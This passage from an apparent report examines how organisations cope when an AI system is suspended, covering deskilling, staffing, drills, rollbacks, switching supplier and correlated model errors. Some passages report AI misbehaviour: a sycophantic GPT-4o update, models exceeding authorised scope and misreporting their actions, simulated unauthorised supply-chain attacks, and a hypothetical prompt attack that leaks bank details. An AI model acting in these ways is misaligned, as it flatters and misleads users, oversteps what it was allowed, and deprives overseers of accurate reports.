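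The first version of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that software developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban. This figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of software that others can download, by developers who listed an employer or other organisation. On a typical day, about 24 in 1,000 of these developers published a release, and the number in Italy fell by about 12 in 1,000 during those two days. Other measures of their activity showed no clear change, and neither did any measure for developers who listed no organisation. The fall in releases disappeared over the next three working days.

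That part of the study included eight comparisons, four measures for each of two groups, and only one was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the ban had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one such result would still be about one in three. They were not independent, so that figure is rough, but it is a good reason to be cautious about the headline finding.

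Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced the study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion. It followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. Experienced developers' overall output did not change systematically, although they did slightly less routine work, such as fixing reported problems. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, and the quality of their work improved. *Beyond Code* (2025), a later paper on AI and programming, summarises the revised study as finding no significant overall effect except a fall in the number of problems closed.

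Kreitmeir and Raschky have a plausible explanation for the surprising improvement among beginners. ChatGPT often gave wrong answers to programming questions in 2023, and beginners were less able to notice the mistakes. Without ChatGPT, they may have spent less time repairing bad code. If so, suspending a faulty system can immediately improve the work of some of its users. An insurer that suspends an error-prone model might similarly recover part of the cost by making better decisions.

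The study is weak evidence of how disruptive a suspension would be today. It covers only four working days after the ban, and developers could still use GitHub Copilot and rival chatbots. Many probably kept using ChatGPT too, since Italians' interest in tools for getting around internet blocks rose soon after the ban. More importantly, ChatGPT in 2023 mostly answered questions, so developers could carry on without it. An AI agent in 2026 can carry out a whole programming task, and a developer who has been supervising ten agents may have to do ten tasks by hand if they are suspended.

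Newer research includes *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of knowledge workers' experiences without language models. Diaries are a good way to find out which tasks people struggle with. To measure the losses from a suspension, researchers would also need to compare the work of similar teams with and without the system, preferably for weeks.

### From short outages to long suspensions

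It is tempting to estimate the cost of a long suspension by multiplying the cost of an hour's outage by the number of hours. This can be badly wrong, because delays build up. Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 claims an hour over a ten-hour day. If its model is off for T hours, 1,000 × T claims have to wait, for T/2 hours on average, even if the insurer could clear the whole queue the moment the model returned. Ignoring what the clerks can do by hand, the total delay is

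1,000 × T × T/2 = 500 × T²

For this insurer, a two-hour outage causes 2,000 hours of delay in total, spread over 2,000 customers who may not even notice. Fable 5 was unavailable for 12 working days, or 120 of the insurer's working hours. An outage that long would cause 7.2 million hours of delay, 3,600 times as much, though it is only 60 times as long.

Clearing the queue takes time as well. If the model can process 12,500 claims a day when it returns and 10,000 new ones arrive each day, it can clear the backlog from a two-hour outage within a day. An outage of 12 working days would leave a backlog of 120,000 claims, which would take another 48 working days to clear. Some customers would have missed a rent payment by then, which faster processing afterwards could not undo.

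But people also adapt, which lowers the cost. The insurer could hire temporary staff in the second week, simplify the rules for small claims or adopt another model. A long suspension may cost less per day as it goes on, if the organisation can find substitutes before the queue does lasting damage. This effect can't be estimated from short outages, because waiting for the service to return is usually cheaper than changing anything.

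Customers may also not know how long a suspension will last. On 27 June, Axios reported that Fable 5 would probably return soon but that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had yet to agree. A firm that expects the model back on Monday will not spend a week rewriting its software to use another one, and it may make the same choice a week later if the model is still unavailable. An announced minimum length would help the firm decide, even if the suspension lasted longer.

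Losses also depend on how many systems are suspended and whether firms still have staff who can do the work without AI. In June, customers kept access to every model except two. If a government suspended the whole class of systems, customers would face the situation of 3 September for weeks instead of 78 minutes, and the repair garages that send the insurer their estimates might lose their own tools at the same time. Losses have been low so far, but past outages happened while many firms still employed people who had done the work before AI, so later losses could be higher.

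In one respect, losses from outages may overstate those from a suspension, because an outage comes without warning, while an organisation can often choose when to start a suspension. With two days' notice, the insurer could finish open cases, copy its records, call in former clerks and tell customers to expect delays. Even one evening's notice would have helped the developers whose work froze on 12 June.

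A suspected flaw can keep doing harm during a notice period. Suppose the £500 million of harm from the insurer's flaw would build up evenly over 50 days, or £10 million a day. If the flaw is 5% likely to be real, two days' notice adds £1 million of expected harm, which is worthwhile if the preparations cut the cost of suspension from £10 million to £8 million. If the flaw is 20% likely, the same notice adds £4 million of expected harm to save £2 million, so the insurer should switch the model off at once. With a security flaw like the one officials feared in Fable 5, even a short notice period could be dangerous, because it would give attackers a reason to hurry.

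## Whether people can take the work back

A fallback that relies on people can fail in three ways. Staff may get worse at a task they no longer practise, there may be too few of them, and people who joined after the AI arrived may never have learned the task. Practice helps staff whose skills have faded, but it can't replace colleagues who have left, and people who never learned the task need training from the beginning.

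### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors did when the tool was off. It used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date.

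The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months after it arrived, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

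But more than the doctors' skill may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can greatly affect what they find. The study adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou thinks other differences between the groups probably remain. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they started highest, as one would expect if those starting rates had been high partly by luck.

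Another result makes it more plausible that the mix of patients changed. After the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with its help, also below the original 28.4%. This could be because the doctors had lost skill and the AI made up for only about half of the loss, or because these patients had fewer adenomas.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, while and after they used AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9%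 to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%, which was not significantly different from the starting rate after adjusting for the patients they saw. The trial cannot rule out a modest loss, since its result for experienced doctors is roughly compatible with a final rate anywhere from 23% to 31%.

Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. If so, a hospital that suspends its AI should expect to perform worst at the beginning. But neither study covers doctors who have relied on AI for ten years. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

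### Experiments that take the AI away

Learning that never happened can easily look like lost skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) separates people who use AI in work they have already mastered from people who are still learning. If an experienced doctor's detection rate falls, the doctor may have lost skill. A student who does badly on a new topic after using a chatbot may have learned less, but had no skill in that topic to lose.

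Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three online experiments. Some participants could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of problems. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The table shows how people did on these three problems, excluding participants who failed basic checks.

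| Experiment | People analysed | Correct, AI group | Correct, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second experiment is a better guide to the effect on fractions than the first. The first excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but kept those in the AI group who had copied the answers. The second used a pretest instead. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

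These experiments mostly measure missed practice and reduced effort. The participants spent only about 15 minutes on the task, and nobody tested them again later, so a 6-point gap is not evidence of a steady decline over years of work.

Experiments on whether AI helps people learn have had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who had been allowed to use AI scored about 63.5% on a test without AI immediately afterwards, compared with 56.3% for the others. A week later they still led by 3.9 percentage points. But Fan describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library scored 17% lower on a later quiz. In another experiment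 in the same review, with 117 people, ChatGPT improved participants' essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned.

How people use the AI may explain much of this variation. Most of the students in Contractor and Reyes' experiment asked ChatGPT to explain things, and the few who had it write for them wrote no better essays than the control group a week later. Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with about 1,000 school pupils. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower in a later exam without it, while those whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers showed no detectable loss. Clerks who must approve a model's drafts as fast as possible probably use AI in the way that teaches them least.

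### People who join after the AI

A new employee may never see the task done by hand. This problem grows each year as experienced staff retire and are replaced by people who have only seen the AI do it.

But training with AI can leave people able to work without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained in colonoscopy with AI and three who had trained without it. Each then performed 1,000 colonoscopies without AI. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. With only three doctors in each group, the difference could easily come from the individual doctors rather than their training. The AI also only pointed out suspicious areas while the trainees handled the camera themselves, so they got much more practice than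 someone who watches an AI agent settle claims from start to finish.

Experience may also affect what people learn from AI at work. Contractor and Reyes cite research by Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers who had used an AI drafting assistant later did better work without it, but junior lawyers did not. If this pattern is common, a firm could see its senior staff improving and miss that nobody is learning to replace them.

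Managers can't judge from work done with AI whether people could do it without AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers and argues that two people can produce the same work with AI while only one has built up skill. Contests that banned AI seemed to admit programmers who had used it to support their practice and exclude those who had used it instead of practising. The data are observational, but testing people without AI is a sensible way for an employer to find out who could take over.

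### What fades first in the cockpit

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step or noticing that an instrument had failed.

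Manual skills also fade without practice. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 airline pilots to fly an approach manually. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did.

Regular training restores some abilities better than others. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner and colleagues tested 18 pilots on emergencies that they had to practise in their regular training. The pilots responded well when an emergency came in its familiar form, but when the same emergency came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. They had kept the rehearsed response but were less able to recognise when they needed it.

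Office workers may have a similar problem. A clerk who has spent three years approving a model's drafts may remember how to fill in the settlement form but fail to notice when a claim is inconsistent. A refresher course that covered only the form would leave out the skill most likely to have faded.

### From fifty people to ten

Staff numbers may matter even more than skill. Suppose a benefits office has 50 caseworkers who each decide 20 applications a day, or 1,000 in total. It adopts a model and stops replacing people who leave, until only ten remain. If it then suspends the model, those ten can decide 200 applications a day, and the other 800 join a queue.

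Even 200 a day may be too high. Suppose four of the ten caseworkers joined after the office adopted the model and never learned to decide applications without it, while the other six have slowed to 60% of their old rate of 20 a day. The office could then decide only 6 × 20 × 0.6 = 72 applications a day. A continuity plan that lists ten caseworkers would not show this loss of capacity.

Triage helps only if there are enough people to do the urgent work. Suppose 150 of each day's applications are urgent because the applicant has no money for food or rent. Sorting all 1,000 applications at one minute each takes nearly 17 hours, about a day's work for two caseworkers. The other eight can decide 160, which is just enough. If the office can decide only 72, at least 78 urgent applications are left undecided on the first day.

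A trained reserve could help the office through a longer suspension. Suppose 20 former caseworkers now work elsewhere in the same organisation, and each spends one day a month deciding applications by hand to stay in practice. During a suspension, all 20 working at 75% of their old speed could add 300 decisions a day. Their practice takes 240 working days a year in total, slightly more than one full-time job, whereas restoring the original team would take 40 extra people. But their other work stops while they help, so the organisation has to decide in advance what it can leave undone.

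The office could also simplify the work, for example by paying 400 small applications a day without review and checking them later. The table shows how these choices affect the backlog, but it doesn't include the time spent on triage.

| Arrangement | Applications dealt with per day | Added to the backlog per day |
|---|---|---|
| Ten caseworkers at full speed | 200 | 800 |
| Ten caseworkers, four untrained and six at 60% speed | 72 | 928 |
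| Ten at full speed, plus 20 reserves | 500 | 500 |
| The same, with 400 small payments made without review | 900 | 100 |

After 20 working days, the last arrangement leaves a backlog of 2,000, compared with 16,000 for ten caseworkers alone. The office will pay some people who aren't entitled to the money and may not recover all of it. That could still be better than leaving thousands of people without an income for a month.

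A reserve of former staff also shrinks over time. If three of the 20 leave each year and nobody replaces them, eight remain after four years. To maintain the reserve, the office has to teach new employees to decide applications by hand, even though the model does most of that work.

### What a real drill tests

Under Shelby's rule, a fallback without resources is not a control, but an organization still has to check whether its resources are enough. The benefits office could switch the model off and count decisions to find out whether its ten caseworkers can decide 200 applications a day or only 72.

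Chemical plants are a useful example for such a drill because stopping the process and running it by hand are separate problems. If an AI system chooses a plant's settings, the automatic shutdown system can still work without it, but it is less certain that operators could keep the plant running. This is already a practical concern, since in 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system control a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days.

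A demanding test would have the operators run such a plant for 72 hours with the AI off. Over three days every shift has to take a turn, whereas a one-hour drill can rely on the best crew. The operators would keep their ordinary control screens, alarms and written procedures, but lose the AI's suggested settings, its filtering of alarms and its forecasts of which equipment will fail.

The plant would set its standards before the drill. For example, operators might have 30 minutes to bring the process within safe limits by hand, and then have to keep it there while producing at least 70% of normal output. Observers would record how long it took to stabilise the plant, how often it left those limits, what mistakes people made and how many of the staff took part. The benefits office could similarly require its staff to decide all 150 urgent applications on the day they arrive, for five days,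 with no more errors than usual. Counting errors matters because tired staff can meet a speed target by deciding carelessly.

The drill should also test who can switch the AI off. A control-room operator might have written permission to do so if sensor data are corrupted, settings start to swing back and forth, or security staff suspect an intrusion. The shift supervisor would then decide how long to keep it off. Some drills should come without warning, because pilots struggled when a familiar emergency surprised them.

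Somebody also needs the authority to hold the drill. A production manager with a monthly target will usually have a reason to postpone it, so the board or the regulator should set a minimum number of drills each year. Only someone outside production, such as the head of safety, should be able to postpone one, and they should have to record why.

When the drill ends, the plant could bring the AI back at first only as an adviser. The operators would keep control for a day or two and compare their choices with the AI's. This would give them more practice and could reveal faults in the AI that they had stopped noticing.

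### The cost and risk of drills

Drills reduce output and may put people in danger. If the benefits office switches its model off for three days, with ten caseworkers working at full speed, it builds up a backlog of 2,400 applications. A three-day drill at the chemical plant cuts production by up to 30%, and mistakes could damage equipment or injure someone.

The disruption from a drill is often easy to reduce. The caseworkers could decide 200 applications a day by hand while the model decides the other 800, so no backlog forms, much as the insurer's clerks handle a daily sample of claims. This would show how fast and how accurately the caseworkers work, but not whether they could sort 1,000 applications or call in the reserve. The office could therefore run this partial test every month and hold a full drill once a year, in a quiet week.

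In medicine, the risk of practising without AI depends on how much the AI was helping. In the Norwegian trial, experienced doctors found polyps about as often with AI as without it, so unaided practice would probably have made little difference to their patients. For less experienced doctors, AI raised the detection rate by 7.6 percentage points. If they did 100 colonoscopies without it, they might find polyps in seven or eight fewer patients. Those doctors may need the practice most, so an experienced colleague should watch the screen with them.

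For scans and documents, the person could decide first and the AI could check afterwards. This protects patients and keeps people in practice, but it doesn't fully test whether they can work alone, because they may look less carefully when they know the AI will check their work. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment on mammograms in which doctors detected less when they expected computer support.

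The danger from a drill is harder to dismiss in a plant. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 happened during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the backup diesel generators started. Grid controllers asked for a delay, which left the test to a less prepared night shift, and the plant's operators had disabled several safety systems. A drill without AI should therefore leave the independent safety equipment on, and any operator should be able to end the drill. The staff who prepared for it should carry it out, and they should practise in a simulator first.

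Some systems may still be too dangerous to test this way. But if a plant can't safely switch off its AI on a quiet day with experts standing by, it probably can't do so safely in an emergency either. In that case, its managers should plan to shut down the whole process if the AI becomes unsafe, and its customers should plan to do without the plant's products.

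## Whether another system or an older version can stand in

When a benefits office with only ten of its fifty caseworkers left suspends its model, it can also return to last month's version or switch to a competitor's model, and keep deciding 1,000 applications a day. This costs much less than keeping extra caseworkers in practice, so many organisations will probably rely on it. It works only if the substitute is still available and can do the job, and it makes applicants safer only if the substitute doesn't have the same flaw.

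### Refusing or reversing an upgrade

Organisations have two common ways to protect themselves from a bad upgrade. Version pinning keeps a customer on one named version of a model until the customer chooses to move. A staged release gives the new version to a small share of users first, so a fault harms fewer people. If a fault gets through anyway, the remaining option is to roll back to the earlier version.

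In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

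The older version was close to an ideal fallback. It had served the same users a week earlier, so nobody had to rewrite software or learn a new tool, and it didn't have the flaw, which the update had introduced.

The case also shows that a staged release can miss problems that nobody measures. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

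Rare problems may not appear in a trial. Suppose the insurer sends 5% of its 10,000 daily claims to a new version for ten days, or 5,000 claims in total. If the new version wrongly refuses one claim in 1,000, the trial should contain about five errors. If it wrongly refuses one in 10,000, the trial has a 61% chance of containing none, even though the fault would affect about one customer a day after full release.

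### Airbus's return to earlier software

Rollback can also work for safety-critical equipment. On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 on JetBlue flight 1230 pitched down in flight. Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. EASA (2026), the European aviation regulator, traced the weakness to a software update in one of the aircraft's computers.

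EASA issued an emergency directive on 28 November. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) reports that it affected around 6,000 aircraft and gave airlines until 30 November to comply. Engineers could reload the earlier software on most of these aircraft between flights, in a few hours at most. The Nation Thailand's *AirAsia completes Airbus A320 software rollback within 24 hours under EASA directive* reports that AirAsia completed the rollback across its whole operational fleet within a day. Flights were disrupted, but regulators did not have to ground every A320.

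The rollback was fast because Airbus had already done the slower work of identifying the faulty version in the four weeks after the JetBlue incident. EASA's later directive names that version as L104 and lists the earlier L103+ as serviceable. An organisation that knows only that its AI model is behaving strangely would not know which earlier version to restore.

Reloading the old software was not enough for some aircraft. ch-aviation understood that older A320s needed new hardware, which takes longer to supply and fit. Returning to an older AI model can be similarly difficult if the systems around it have changed. For example, if the insurer's new model stores its notes on each claim in a format the old model can't read, the old model can handle new claims but not the thousands already in progress. The insurer could avoid this by keeping the old format until it is confident in the upgrade.

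### Security fixes and forced retirement

Refusing every update would be dangerous, because some updates fix security flaws. But updates can also cause failures, and withdrawing a faulty one restores the old version only if the damaged system can still accept it. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Many of the crashed computers, however, could not start up to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

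Some customers had set CrowdStrike's main program to stay a version or two behind. This didn't help, because the setting did not cover the small, frequent updates that tell the program which attacks to look for, and the faulty update was one of these. A customer who could have refused these updates would have avoided the crash but been slower to recognise new attacks.

Pinning an AI model can create the same conflict. Suppose attackers find a prompt that makes the benefits office's agent reveal applicants' bank details. The supplier fixes this in version 5, but version 5 also acts without permission more often. If the office stays on version 4, it has to block the attack some other way, perhaps by removing the agent's access to bank details. The supplier could avoid the conflict by offering the security fix separately. Suppliers of conventional software often do this for older versions, and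 an AI supplier can sometimes do it by adding a filter around the model instead of retraining it.

A customer can also pin a version only for as long as the supplier keeps running it. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, though developers could still use the older model through OpenAI's programming interface. Many users objected, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again. The August removal was a product decision, not a safety suspension, but it shows that a supplier can withdraw a fallback at short notice and can restore it quickly if it has kept the old model running.

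A contract could require the supplier to keep the previous version available for a fixed period. The customer could also run an open-weight model on its own computers, where the supplier cannot retire it. It would then have to secure and update that copy itself, which a small office may do worse than a large supplier. In IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*, Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security suggests that companies might combine leading models with older and open-weight ones.

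### Whether the older model is safer

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, customers kept the models they already had. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the new model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking with the user, and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved by becoming less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI therefore had to weigh this improvement against the risk that the model would persist in unauthorised actions.

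GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, stayed on sale. The day after the news broke, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol. In *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*, Wheatley (2026) describes it as a cheaper model of similar ability. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra (Webtekno, *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*), so customers skipped a version.

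But an older model is not always safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model will exceed its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. However, Mint reports that in a different test, by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it trusts.

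The results conflict less than they seem, because the tests give the models different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI also designed its test after an incident involving its own agents, so it may have been especially careful to prevent that behaviour in the new model. If a customer has lost confidence in GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol could be a better or worse substitute depending on the fault. The customer needs to test the older model for that fault, and then for faults the newer model had corrected.

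### Changing supplier

Switching to a competitor avoids faults specific to one supplier, but it takes more work than a rollback. The layer of software that Shelby recommends between a firm's applications and its models handles the connection between them. He also advises firms that may need to switch suppliers not to use features that only one offers. The firm still has to adapt its prompts, the written instructions that its staff may have spent months adjusting to suit one model. It also has to reconnect its records and tools and teach staff where the new model tends to go wrong.

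In April 2026, Anthropic's automated systems suspended more than 60 accounts at the financial technology company Belo for suspected violations of its usage policy, Business Today reports. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, said the company had lost the integrations, conversation histories and "skills" (saved instructions for particular tasks) that it kept with this one supplier. Anthropic restored access after more than 15 hours and called the suspension a false positive.

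Belo could have opened an account with a competitor that afternoon, but the new model would have started without any of this material. A second supplier is therefore much more useful to a firm that keeps its own copies of its instructions and records. What happened to Belo suggests that a firm may not discover what it has stored with a supplier until it loses access. The episode isn't evidence about whether Anthropic's models were safe, and Molina gave no figure for Belo's losses. He afterwards recommended having more than one AI platform, but said that a firm then has to train its staff on each one and maintain integrations that don't easily transfer.

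A government order gives some idea of how long a larger organisation might need to replace an AI system. In February 2026 President Trump told US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to drop limits on how the military could use its models. Most agencies were to stop immediately, but the Defense Department and some others had six months to phase the products out. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the order in March. The order is poor evidence of what a complete replacement would have required, because the court intervened and the dispute was about terms of use, not a safety fault. Still, even an administration that wanted to drop a supplier immediately gave its most dependent agencies six months. If those agencies had learned of a dangerous flaw instead, they would have needed another fallback during that time.

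Part of the work can be done in advance. Suppose the insurer will accept a replacement model only if it refuses fewer than one valid claim in 100. It could keep 300 valid claims, already settled by experienced clerks, and run them through the competitor's model. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no wrong refusals would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A perfect score would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the model meets the standard, if the 300 claims resemble the ones now arriving. The test might take an hour if the insurer has the claims ready, but assembling them during an emergency could take the clerks weeks.

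### Shared causes of failure

A backup is most valuable if it fails at different times and for different reasons from the main system. Common-cause failure, in which one cause disables both systems, can remove most of the benefit even if such causes are fairly rare.

Suppose each of two systems is unavailable 2% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are unavailable for 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time, or about three and a half hours a year. Now suppose a fifth of the causes affect both systems, perhaps because they rent computers from the same company. Shared causes then disable both for 0.4% of the time, and each system is also unavailable for another 1.6% for reasons of its own. The total is

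0.004 + (0.016 × 0.016) ≈ 0.43%

That is about 37 hours a year, more than ten times as much. When the first system fails, the second is also unavailable about 21% of the time, rather than 2%.

Adding a third system with the same shared causes of failure hardly helps, because the 0.4% from those causes remains. Halving the failures that affect only one system would also help little, reducing the total from 0.43% to about 0.41%. The insurer would do better to find out what the two systems have in common and separate them.

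The same reasoning applies to safety flaws, but shared flaws are harder to measure than simultaneous outages, which anyone can see. If two models both mishandle an unusual claim, each will return a confident answer, and nobody may notice that they made the same mistake.

### Independent programs with the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. One proposal, N-version programming, was to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions and take the majority answer. If the teams made unrelated mistakes, the majority would almost always be right.

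Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs by students at two American universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Six programs passed all one million tests, and each of the others passed more than 99%. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those.

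The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Different people had found the same parts of the problem difficult, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson examined appeared in programs from both universities.

Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The experiment had studied one small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that calculations assuming independence would overstate the reliability of extra versions, not that extra versions were useless.

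AI has made the experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents running 23 models write programs from the same specification in three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed an initial screening. In a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if their failures had been independent. Majority voting still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 tests on average, while a group of three failed 131, and about two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. If failures had been independent, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure in the million tests.

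The choice of models matters more than the number of programs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Combining five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, the gain was less than 30% of the expected improvement. This is a reason to prefer another supplier's model to a second copy or a close relative of the suspended one.

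Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. An organisation's own instructions can cause the same problem. If the benefits office's rules don't explain how to count a self-employed applicant's income, every model may make the same wrong guess. Changing supplier would not correct that, but rewriting the rules might.

### Shared errors in language models

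Language models also tend to make the same mistakes when they answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On a second, larger leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

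When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company. The difference was fairly small, at about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the other, after adjusting for characteristics such as accuracy. More accurate models shared more errors, even if they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A firm that used one as a backup for the other would have gained almost no protection against this kind of error.

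Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate the problem, because question writers include wrong answers meant to be tempting. Some of the agreement could also come from mistakes in the answer key, which would mark several models wrong for giving the same correct answer.

Newer studies mostly find the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not show which model was right.

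*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar designs as possible reasons. But even excellent forecasters would have correlated errors, because when an event they all sensibly thought unlikely happens, they all appear wrong in the same direction. These figures therefore overstate how much the models share a flaw.

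As a substitute, a less capable model may protect better against shared mistakes than a leading competitor, although it makes more mistakes of its own. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that pick the better of two answers. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different suppliers, about the same as between different versions of Gemini (0.40), but at only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one. On a second set of comparisons, Gemini judges shared hardly more errors with each other than open-weight judges did, so the pattern may depend on the task.

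Comparing models in pairs can also miss questions that every model fails. Suppose three models each fail on 10 questions out of 100, and every pair has two failures in common. If those are the same two questions for every pair, all three models fail on them and a firm has no working substitute for those questions. The pairwise figures would be the same if each pair shared a different two questions, but then at least one model would be right on every question.

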